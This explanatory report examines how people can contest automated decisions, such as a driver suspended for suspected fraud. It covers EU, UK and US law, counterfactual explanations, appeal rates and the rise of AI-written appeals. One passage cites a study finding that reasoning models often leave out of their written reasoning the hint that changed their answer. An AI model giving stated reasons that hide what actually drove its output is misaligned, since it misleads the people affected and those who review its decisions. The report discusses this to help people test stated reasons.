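Under the directive, the company would have to give the driver written reasons no later than the day her suspension takes effect. She could discuss them with a competent, trained and authorised contact person, and then ask for a review, which the company must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the company would have to correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate her. It would also have to take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which might mean changing the software or no longer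 using it. The directive is the only law considered here that expressly links an individual's successful challenge to fixing the system.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a driver in a country that missed the deadline cannot rely on the directive alone to hold her company to these terms.

The EU AI Act also applies when a human takes part in the decision. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk uses include some credit scoring, hiring, and decisions about ending people's work, so the driver's case would probably qualify. The deployer has to explain the AI system's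 role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 gives people no right to reply or have anyone reconsider the decision.

It is also unclear whether people can use the right yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) lists Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, among the provisions with new dates. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which took effect in August 2026, so on a literal reading people can already ask for explanations. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, so a deployer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and that it does not have to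 give explanations before then.

### Britain and the United States

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. Companies may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, though stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

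These safeguards still apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can also make regulations that define which kinds of involvement count. For a British driver, the main change is that human involvement may come after the suspension instead of before it. Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment suggests that she might find this nearly as acceptable, but it would not make up for the days of work she lost.

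Colorado passed the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act in 2026 and published an interim draft of the rules for applying it on 6 October. The rules cover disclosure, correction and reconsideration, and critics are still arguing about how specific they should be. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill points out that telling a job applicant that an employer considered "employment information" does not help much. The applicant needs to know, for example, that the record showed four months of relevant experience when the job required twelve. That could reveal that a job is missing from the record or that the system wrongly ignored some experience. Thornhill also asked the state to require records of what human reviewers actually considered, which would make token review easier to detect.

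California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from 1 July 2027. Under the law, as SmarterArticles describes it, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must first corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot, the employer may not use the output.

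The duty to corroborate is more demanding than a duty to review, because the reviewer needs evidence from outside the system. But the worker has no part in the corroboration and learns about the system only afterwards, from a notice that names a contact and offers a description of the data used. An earlier bill would have required advance notice, but the governor vetoed it in 2025. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, and workers cannot sue under the Act themselves.

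The table compares what each law gives an affected person, with its status in December 2026.

| Law and status | Notice | Reasons | Chance to respond | Human review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU GDPR**, in force | That solely automated decisions take place | How the system used the person's data, on request | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated | Complaint, court action, compensation |
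| **UK GDPR**, new articles in force since February 2026 | Information about the decision, if solely automated | How the system used the person's data, on request | Yes, if solely automated | Yes, if solely automated | Complaint, court action, compensation |
| **EU AI Act**, notice duty postponed and start of Article 86 unclear | That a high-risk system is in use | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None | No right to a review | Complaint to a regulator |
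| **EU Platform Work Directive**, due in national law by 2 December 2026 | Which automated systems the platform uses | In writing, by the day a suspension takes effect | Discussion with a contact person | A human decides on suspensions, and the platform answers review requests within two weeks | Correction or compensation |
| **Colorado's 2026 law**, rules still in draft in October | Disclosure | Level of detail under debate | Correction of personal data | Reconsideration | A changed decision, if reconsideration succeeds |
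| **California SB 947**, from 1 July 2027 | After the decision | Description of the data used, on request | A named contact | Before the decision, without the worker | Penalties, which only public authorities can seek |

People also need to know about their rights under the GDPR and UK GDPR to use them. PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they could ask for human intervention.

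### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may soon weaken Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. It would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

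The proposal would also make the contract exception easier to use. At present, a company that could reasonably have a person decide will struggle to show that automation is *necessary* for the contract. Under the proposal, the company would not be barred from automating the decision just because a person could make it.

EU governments, which negotiate in the Council, seem to have accepted only part of this. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, again described the article as a right. But it kept the statement that a company may automate a decision even if a human could make it, and added that the company should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

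The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February, after which the two will have to negotiate a final text. Until they do, Article 22 remains as it was when the French drivers complained. If the easier contract exception survives, a company like the driver's could argue that it needs automatic suspensions to manage its contracts with thousands of drivers, even though its staff could check each case first. The driver would keep her right to human intervention, but might be able to use it only after losing her account.

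## Notice, reasons and a hearing before the decision takes effect

Whatever the law requires, the company could write to the driver before suspending her, set out what it suspects, and give her a day or two to answer. Students in Lind, Kanfer and Earley's experiment thought a procedure was fairer when they spoke before the decision. One reply about the dialysis clinic could also prevent the suspension and save her from losing any income, but she can only send it if she knows what the company suspects.

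### What an objection needs

The driver could object that the company has wrong data about her, that its rule is bad, that it applied a good rule wrongly in her case, or that whoever made the decision had no authority to do so. Each objection depends on different information, which a useful notice would include.

| Information in the notice | Example for the driver | Ground it supports |
|---|---|---|
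| That there is a decision, and who or what is making it | Fraud software plans to suspend your account tomorrow, and no employee has checked this | No authority to decide |
| The data used | A list of the eleven trips, with times and places | Wrong data |
| The rule or model behaviour that mattered | Many short trips with one passenger count as a sign of fraud | Wrong rule |
| What would count as an error | We suspend drivers for faking rides, so a real passenger with a real reason to travel clears you | Wrong application |
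| How to respond | Send documents to this address by Thursday, and a named employee will read them | All four |

The words "suspected fraud" give her almost none of this information. The fourth row is easy to overlook, but without it she might write about her six clean years on the app, when the company only needs to know whether the rides were real.

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which the plaintiff accused an arbitrator (a private judge) of exceeding their authority, partly by using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, leaving open whether using AI this way exceeds an arbitrator's authority. People can raise this objection only if they know that AI was used in the decision.

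### How a counterfactual explanation works

Deployers often fill in the third row with a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the driver that seven trips would not have led to a suspension. Suppose a bank gives each loan applicant a score, with income and debt in thousands of euros:

score = 0.5 × income + 2 × years in current job − debt

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 20. One applicant earns €40,000, has been in her job for three years and owes €8,000. Her score is 20 + 6 − 8 = 18, so the bank rejects her.

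She is 2 points short. The bank divides 2 by each feature's weight to find how far that feature would have to change. She would need €4,000 more income (2 ÷ 0.5), one more year in her job (2 ÷ 2), or €2,000 less debt (2 ÷ 1). To decide which change is smallest, the bank needs a common unit, often the standard deviation, which measures how much applicants differ from one another.

| Change that flips the result | Standard deviation among applicants | Size of the change in standard deviations |
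|---|---|---|
| €4,000 more income | €16,000 | 0.25 |
| One more year in the job | 5 years | 0.20 |
| €2,000 less debt | €4,000 | 0.50 |

The bank therefore tells her that she would have got the loan with one more year in her job. If all three features could change at once, an even smaller change would be enough, about 0.15 standard deviations. But few people would find it useful to hear that they needed roughly €1,400 more income, seven more months in the job and €180 less debt. With a more complex model, the bank cannot find the smallest change by dividing by a weight, so its software tries many altered versions of the application and keeps the successful one closest to the original.

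The explanation helps her comply with the bank's rule, though the smallest change is not always the easiest. She may be able to pay off €2,000 long before the year is up.

### Why it rarely supports an objection

Now suppose the bank's record is out of date, because she has already repaid €3,000. Her true score is 21, and she should have the loan. The explanation about her job doesn't reveal this error, so she may wait a year for a loan she already qualified for. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mistake in a mortgage application and suggest showing people their records and asking whether they are correct.

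An objection to the rule itself needs a different kind of counterfactual. Advice on what to change has to concern things people can change, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they can't, such as race or age, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. Huang and Grote also point out that discrimination may appear only when several attributes are changed together. A hiring model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but interview her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two yes-or-no attributes and 1,023 for ten. The deployer can also choose which of many true counterfactuals to send, and has little reason to pick one that would help the rejected person sue.

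Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to contest a decision. Huang and Grote describe Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over the use of personality tests in hiring. Behm would benefit from learning that a better test result would have brought an interview, but would also have to show that the illness lowered the result and had little bearing on the work.

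In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The model has presumably learned a link between vegan diets and iron deficiency. The man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the link probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual gives him a good argument against the prediction, but only if he knows enough about iron to recognise it.

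Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision, and define four ways the software can be wrong. They write *x* for the person's true features and *x̃* for the recorded ones. The actual decision is *d̂*(*x̃*), the epistemically correct one is *d*(*x*), and *y* is the truth about the person. The true probability is *p*, and the model's estimate of it is *p̂*.

| Level | Definition | Meaning for the driver |
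|---|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *y* | She is innocent |
| Epistemically contestable | *d̂*(*x̃*) ≠ *d*(*x*) | Her true features do not justify suspension |
| Somewhere contestable | *d̂*(*x′*) ≠ *d*(*x′*) for some *x′* close to *x̃* | The software decides wrongly about her or someone like her |
| Somewhere inaccurate | *p̂*(*x′*) ≠ *p*(*x′*) for some *x′* close to *x̃* | The software misjudges the probability of fraud for her or someone like her |

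They prove that a counterfactual, even combined with a correct intuition that similar people deserve the same decision, reaches only the third level. In one of their examples, the only feature of each applicant is their probability of repaying a loan. The lender wants to approve people from 0.5 upwards, but its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 learns that the lender would have approved her at 0.26. She rightly thinks that two such similar people should get the same decision, but both should be rejected, and the lender's error was to approve people at 0.26.

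They also found a strange case in a real dataset of 1,000 German borrowers. A model rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. This was the closest counterfactual among all the rejected applicants, and the model was deliberately overcomplicated. It was right only 68 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for approving everyone. The case therefore illustrates the problem but is not evidence of how often it happens.

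Someone who received that explanation would still have good reason to demand that a person review the decision. Huang and Grote distinguish information that should trigger a review from information that should overturn the decision, and they require only the first. By that standard, a strange counterfactual is useful because it should lead the company to review the case, even though it isn't sufficient reason to reopen the account.

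### Evidence that can change the result

Freiesleben and colleagues make a recommendation for each of their three grounds for reversal. For wrong data, they recommend showing people the data about them and letting them test corrections, which they call what-if access. The loan applicant would enter €5,000 as her debt and see the result change to approval. If she can prove the new figure, the bank must either approve the loan or admit that it doubts its own model.

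For predictive multiplicity, they recommend reporting how much the models disagree about the person. Suppose the company trains 20 models that are about equally accurate overall but differ in arbitrary training choices. Twelve would suspend the driver and 8 would not. If her features justify suspension, 8 of the models are wrong about her, and if they do not, 12 are. Either way, a model picked at random from the 20 has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

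This should trouble a company that wants to be 90 per cent sure before it suspends anyone, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. The 40 per cent applies to a model picked before anyone knows what it will decide. It is not the probability that this particular suspension is wrong, and most of the models produce the same decision.

The last recommendation is to accept evidence outside the model's inputs, such as the letter from the clinic. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision-maker weighs it perfectly. A hurried reviewer who believes a forged letter does not meet that condition, but the result still supports letting people submit additional evidence.

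Huang and Grote similarly propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker. They compare the case worker to a doctor, who knows what to ask a patient with an unexplained headache. The driver might never think to mention why her passenger travels so often, but a case worker who had handled similar cases would ask.

Disclosure also carries risks. By querying a model enough times, people can reconstruct it or infer private information from it, and a fraudster could learn how many repeat trips they can make without being flagged. The company could reasonably show the driver her eleven trips without revealing the threshold. She then couldn't fully challenge the rule, but she could correct the data and explain who the passenger was, which are the objections most likely to help her.

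### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models can give reasons in ordinary prose, which people may find easier to answer than a counterfactual. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to sort cases by their legal merits and then give specific reasons for each result. They distinguish faithful explanations, which reveal how a system works, from merely plausible ones. Fluent writing doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, since a model could write an equally convincing paragraph for the opposite decision.

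*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested this with multiple-choice questions. The researchers added hints about the answer and examined cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 only 39 per cent, which shows that a model can leave out the information that changed its answer. The percentages may not apply to the systems that companies use now, because newer models have replaced both and a multiple-choice test differs from a fraud investigation.

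An objector who relies on such a reason may waste her effort. Suppose the notice gives suspicious detours as the reason, and the driver spends an evening proving that the roads were closed. If the real cause was the repeat passenger, the software may suspend her again as soon as the company reruns it. If it was her surname, she will probably never find out. In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, reasons about a person's own case made decisions seem fairer, so a false but specific reason might also persuade her not to object.

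The company can test a stated reason by changing the fact it mentions and running the case again. If direct routes still lead to a suspension, the detours were not necessary for the decision, although they may have been one of several sufficient causes. Counterfactuals have an advantage here, because one obtained by rerunning the model is true of that model, whereas a reason a language model writes afterwards may not be.

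The company could also commit itself to the reasons it gives. If the driver disproves them, it would have to leave her account open, and it could act on another suspicion only after sending a new notice. This would keep the company from changing its case against her partway through and give it a motive to check its reasons before sending them. But it would not reveal what was actually wrong with the software, and the same fault could affect other drivers.

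### What people say they need

Few affected people have the time or training to question software, so their lawyers are a useful source on what that requires. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community, mostly lawyers who represent defendants who can't afford to hire a lawyer. The interviews covered software that the government uses to help convict people, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and DNA analysis.

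The first problem was finding out that software was involved. Several participants believed that police hid their use of facial recognition, and one said the police would mention only that an eyewitness had identified the suspect. DNA laboratories sometimes reported results from statistical software without naming it. Lawyers then had to recognise the software from the wording of a probability, which most had never learned to do.

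Often the information they needed did not exist. One participant asked a company for its bug reports and learned that there were none. Another said that police were required to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 facial recognition results. Laboratories tended to run DNA software only under the prosecution's theory of the case, so the defence could not see what results another theory would have produced. A right to information helps little in such cases, because a deployer cannot disclose what it never recorded. The ride-hailing company would have to decide what to save before any driver objects.

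Companies also refused to share information, claiming it was a trade secret. One participant described a confidentiality agreement that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert from telling the court about a fault without the company's permission. When judges allowed a thorough examination, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. That may help the defendant, but any fault in the software stays hidden from later defendants.

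Jin and Salehi recruited participants through a defence lawyers' mailing list and personal contacts, and did not interview police, prosecutors or developers. Their study shows what can go wrong but not how often, and some of the suspicions about police may be unfounded. (A separate investigation did find evidence that at least one police department had deliberately hidden its use of facial recognition from courts.)

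*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) reports that most of the people and organisations that made submissions to a public consultation on AI saw contesting an AI decision as similar to contesting a human one, and wanted the same processes, especially review by a person. But those processes may not be enough, because a person reviewing a DNA result would lack the same records as the defence lawyers.

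*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) also proposes that deployers explain the reasons for their design choices. The driver could then learn why the company treats repeat passengers as suspicious, and whether anyone had considered patients and commuters. She would need this kind of information to challenge the rule. Yurrita and colleagues did not test the idea. A notice that included every design choice would be too long to read, so a short notice, with the rest available on request, would probably suit most drivers better.

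### Checking the machine's summary

The American Arbitration Association, which runs private proceedings for settling disputes, has built a form of hearing into its AI arbitrator. The association announced the launch on 3 November 2025 in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system handles two-party construction disputes that involve only documents and no live witnesses, and both parties must agree to use it.

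American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. It produces a timeline and an overview of the case, including the positions and key issues, on which the parties can comment.
4. It analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit its summaries of those issues and give it feedback.
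5. It drafts a decision, which the human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator did not properly understand their evidence or arguments. Checking the summary lets them see whether they were understood before anyone decides. Esaiasson, Gilljam and Persson found that people who lose often doubt that anyone listened, and an accurate summary might convince them better than a promise to listen. Checking also catches omissions early, because a party will probably notice if the system has overlooked an invoice it sent.

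But the parties do not see the analysis in step 4 or the draft decision, so they cannot object if the system interprets the invoice correctly but gives it too little weight. Only the human arbitrator can catch that error before the decision is final. In terms of the four grounds, the parties can correct the data but have much less chance to challenge how the system applies the rules.

There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) notes that the system had issued no decisions by March 2026, partly because both sides must consent. The association advertises cases that are 20 to 25 per cent faster and at least 35 per cent cheaper, but these figures predate the launch. In October 2025, American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* attributed them to "early testing". The association also told Bloomberg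 Government that the tool could cut cases from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent, or about twice what it advertises. None of these figures measures how often parties correct the summaries or whether the corrections change decisions.

The ride-hailing company could adopt this idea at fairly low cost. Before suspending the driver, it could send her a summary stating that she carried the same passenger on eleven short trips in two weeks and that it knows of no reason for them. She would see at once what information the company lacked. She would still have less protection than the construction firms, because she never agreed to the process and the company is not neutral. The company should therefore also show her the draft decision, leaving out only details that would help people cheat.

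The main argument against waiting for her answer is that a real fraudster could go on collecting bonuses in the meantime. The company could deal with this by withholding the disputed bonuses for a few days while she keeps driving.

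## Who appeals, and what it costs them

The company may suspend the driver without asking for her reply, or after a reply that did not persuade it. She can then appeal, which takes time she could spend finding other work. Many people in her position never appeal, even where most appeals succeed.

### Appeal and overturn rates

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that insure 33 million mostly older Americans. These plans often require a doctor to get approval before treating a patient. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy organisation KFF, shows how often people appeal when the insurer refuses.

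In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets people complain to a social media platform about its moderation decisions, and the platform may not use software alone to decide those complaints. People can also take their dispute to an independent body, and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a year of such disputes.

In Britain, someone who loses a benefit decision usually has to ask the government to reconsider before appealing to a tribunal. *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026* (2026) gives the results for all social security appeals, and *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers the main disability benefit, PIP.

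| Setting | How many appeal | How many appeals succeed | Share of decisions automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7%, fully or partly | Unknown |
| Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | Unknown | 59% of the cases it could examine | Unknown |
| British benefit tribunals, April to June 2026 | For PIP, 34% of completed reconsiderations | 60% of cases cleared at a hearing | Unknown |

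Medicare Advantage insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, and about 3.6 million of those refusals were never appealed. People may have appealed when they had a stronger case, so the 80.7 per cent success rate is weak evidence of how many of the other refusals were wrong. Some appeals may also have succeeded only because the doctor had left a document out of the original request.

*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), which contains KFF's latest figures, gives an overturn rate of 67 per cent for 2025. The apparent fall may not be real, because the new figure covers only large insurers and non-urgent requests. Insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the figures include no appeal rate for 2025. An insurer that reports overturning 0 per cent of refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

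Appeals Centre Europe's 59 per cent covers only a small part of its work. In 72 per cent of its decisions, the platform never sent the content in dispute, and the centre decided for the user by default. Users did worst in disputes over account suspensions, which are the most like the driver's. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but could examine fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35 per cent of those it examined. Platforms do not have to follow the centre's decisions, so a user can win and still have no account. The centre has no consistent data on whether platforms comply, and its figures also leave out complaints that platforms settled themselves.

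In Britain, tribunal hearings overturned only 3 per cent of initial PIP decisions, although claimants won 60 per cent of social security hearings overall. The first figure is much lower because most PIP decisions never reach a hearing. Some claimants got what they wanted the first time, others gave up before a hearing, and the government conceded 19 per cent of PIP appeals before they were heard.

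### Whether an appeal is worth it

Economists would expect the driver to appeal when she stands to gain more than she stands to lose:

*p* × *V* > *T* + *M* + *S* + *R*

Here *p* is her estimate of her chance of success, and *V* is what success is worth to her. On the other side are her losses in time (*T*), money (*M*) and stress (*S*), and the risk of retaliation (*R*), which is the chance that the company punishes her for complaining multiplied by how much that would harm her.

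Suppose drivers value their time at €15 an hour. The table compares an honest driver who has lost her account, a fraudster who has lost his, and a driver whose app failed to pay an €8 bonus she clearly earned.

| | Honest driver, account | Fraudster, account | Honest driver, €8 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 15% | 95% |
| Value of success | €2,000 | €2,000 | €8 |
| **Expected gain** | **€1,200** | **€300** | **€7.60** |
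| Time | €90 | €90 | €7.50 |
| Money | €20 | €20 | €0 |
| Stress | €50 | €50 | €2 |
| Risk of retaliation | €40 | €40 | €5 |
| **Total cost** | **€200** | **€200** | **€14.50** |
| Worth appealing? | Yes | Yes | No |

The bonus is the clearest mistake of the three and the only one that nobody appeals. An appeal is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least the cost of appealing divided by the value at stake. This threshold is 10 per cent for an account but 181 per cent for the bonus, so appealing the bonus would not be worthwhile even for a driver who was certain to win. If the same fault costs 10,000 drivers €8 each, the company keeps €80,000 and may never receive a complaint.

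People do not calculate this precisely. A driver may appeal over €8 because she is furious. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) use a similar model in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They note that it often describes large groups well, but that stigma and other psychological obstacles also affect individuals.

The model does help explain why people don't always appeal most where they have the best chance. In traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to the private plans, people appealed 19.6 per cent of refusals for ambulance transport in 2022, and 26.3 per cent of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment and supplies, people appealed only 1.5 per cent of refusals, although 63.9 per cent of the appeals succeeded. One possible reason is that an ambulance company can lose payment for a whole series of trips and has office staff to handle the appeal,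 while a patient who needs a special mattress may have nobody to handle it.

### Who gives up

Records of appeals contain little about people who never appealed. Drawing on earlier research, Schmitz and colleagues report that obstacles such as fees and appointments disproportionately deter people who are poor, less comfortable with technology or otherwise vulnerable.

Poverty gives a driver a stronger reason to appeal, because losing income matters more when she has no savings, but it also makes it harder for her to pay for documents, take a morning off or wait for an answer. According to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026), a British benefit appeal takes about eight months. A driver who had to wait that long would need another job, and getting her account back would then be worth less to her.

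The driver may also fear making things worse. A British tribunal can reduce an existing benefit award as well as increase it, so a claimant who already receives something has more to lose than one who receives nothing. Some people never consider whether to appeal, because they do not know that they can appeal or cannot tell from the notice that anything went wrong.

Many of those who do appeal have no help. Figures from Law Centre NI (2026) show that in Northern Ireland, 60 of 74 appeals about Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people who need care, involved no representative in the year to March 2026. An adviser can save a claimant time and stress, and can also correct a mistaken belief that the case is hopeless. (Comparing success rates with and without advisers would exaggerate their effect if advisers mostly take on strong cases.)

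### Making appeals easier

A union or consumer group can make even the €8 bonus worth pursuing. If it spends €5,000 on one complaint for all 10,000 drivers, with the same 95 per cent chance of success, the expected recovery is €76,000. Commercial representatives can also make small claims worth pursuing, but they may bring weak cases if they earn more by filing more. In the Netherlands, firms filed so many objections to property tax valuations that the government stopped them from collecting fees on some kinds of objection.

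A deployer can also review decisions without waiting for anyone to object. In Medicare Advantage, a patient or doctor has to make the first appeal, but if the insurer upholds its refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The two other insurance markets in KFF's latest analysis have no such automatic review, and their insurers overturned fewer refusals on appeal (47 and 43 per cent, against 67 in Medicare Advantage). Federal inspectors have suggested that insurers check their refusals more carefully when they know an outsider will see them. That is plausible, though the markets also differ in their patients and treatments.

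The ride-hailing company could, for example, review every suspension longer than three days. This would protect drivers who are too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal. But it would cost the company more and would not help with the €8 bonuses.

Another option is to suspend the decision until somebody reviews it, so that the driver can keep working. This protects her income, but it also gives people a reason to appeal when they expect to lose. If a review takes two weeks and a driver earns €500 a week, a fraudster with no chance of success gains €1,000 by appealing. A faster review reduces that incentive and helps honest drivers too.

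Deadlines and forms matter as well. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about content removed or accounts suspended in the previous six months, which leaves time to recover from an illness or find an adviser. Even six months would be of little use to the driver if the period began before she knew what the company had counted against her. The centre's form is available in only seven languages, but language does not seem to be a decisive barrier, since users in Lithuania submitted the second-highest number of eligible disputes per person without a form in Lithuanian.

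### An experiment with extra steps

Organisations that receive too many appeals often make appealing harder, hoping to deter appeals that have no chance of succeeding. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in a picture-sharing Reddit community of more than 29 million people. Volunteer moderators ban users who break the rules, and banned users can appeal by messaging the moderators.

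The researchers built a bot that replied to each appeal with a link to a form and hid the appeal from moderators until the user had completed the form. It asked which rule had led to the ban, what the user had done and why, and what they would do differently. Users also had to pick which of five sample comments the community should allow. A human moderator still made every decision. Half of the users who finished the form took less than five minutes.

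Over four months in 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 880 users to appeal with or without these extra steps.

| | Usual process | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals made | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Abusive appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators had 70 per cent fewer appeals to read and granted almost as many, 42 compared with 48. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. The standard margin of error ranges from a slight increase in successful appeals to a loss of about half of them.

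To find out who gave up on the form, Atreja and colleagues trained software on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict, from a user's first message, how likely moderators were to grant the appeal. Users with weaker prospects were more likely to give up. According to the researchers' equation, about 74 per cent of users with almost no chance would do so, compared with 34 per cent of those with an even chance. Of the 311 users who did not finish, 259 had written nothing that the researchers' software classed as abusive.

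The form also suited appeals for a second chance. Moderators wanted to know whether users understood the rules and had reflected on their behaviour, so successful appeals often came from people who had broken a rule. A user banned by mistake would struggle to explain what they would do differently, and so would the dialysis driver, because she would drive the patient again. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they did not know why they had been banned, although all of them should have received a reason.

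### Weak appeals and weak appellants

An extra step filters out weak appeals if it is easier for someone with a good case than for someone with a bad one. Asking the driver where her passenger was going is one such step, because she can answer in a minute, while a fraudster has to invent a destination that a phone call won't disprove.

Other steps are difficult for reasons unrelated to the case, so they filter out the people least able to complete them. A €30 fee deters a poor driver more than a rich one, whether or not either committed fraud. A long form in English deters people who read English slowly. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened on Reddit, but they collected no information about users' backgrounds.

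The ride-hailing company could check its process by investigating a random sample of abandoned appeals. If those drivers are innocent about as often as drivers who finished, the extra steps reduce the company's workload without selecting the stronger cases. The company should also look at who abandoned their appeals, since steps that work well on average may still exclude nearly everyone who has trouble writing.

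### Appeals written with AI

Atreja and colleagues asked open-ended questions because convincing regret takes some effort to fake. Their experiment ended in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A chatbot can now write a thoughtful apology in seconds.

Chatbots also help people with good cases who write badly or find official language intimidating. If a chatbot cuts the time needed to claim the €8 bonus from half an hour to five minutes, and halves the stress, the total cost falls from €14.50 to €7.25. That is just below the expected gain of €7.60, so complaining becomes worthwhile, possibly for thousands of drivers at once.

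Something like this seems to be happening to public bodies. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources linked a surge in the number or complexity of submissions to AI. Some German social courts, for instance, attribute much of a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. Some submissions exceeded 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues stress that their collection cannot prove that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

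The British evidence is similar. New social security appeals rose by 55 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the number of cases tribunals cleared rose by only 9 per cent. Scottish Legal News, in an article about a 39 per cent increase in employment tribunal claims, reports that judges see AI increasing the volume and complexity of submissions. *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that judges describe the evidence on complexity as anecdotal. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI, housing reform and greater awareness of rights among the explanations for a rise in complaints to the Property Ombudsman.

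Even applications for judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, are rising. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 in England and Wales in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge of the court suspects that people without lawyers are using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson find this striking because judicial review is harder to start than an ordinary complaint.

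The figures so far show no such surge in American health insurance. People appealed 11.7 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2023 and 11.5 per cent in 2024. Any later rise would be hard to see because the 2025 figures do not include the number of appeals.

The quality of the additional appeals matters more than their number. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the office, which handles complaints about EU institutions, received 54 per cent more complaints in 2025, partly because people learned from AI tools that it existed. Complaints outside its remit, often because they did not concern an EU institution, rose by 62 per cent. But complaints within its remit also rose, from 875 to 1,241, and it opened 19 per cent more inquiries. AI therefore seems to have brought in both misdirected complaints and some that deserved attention.

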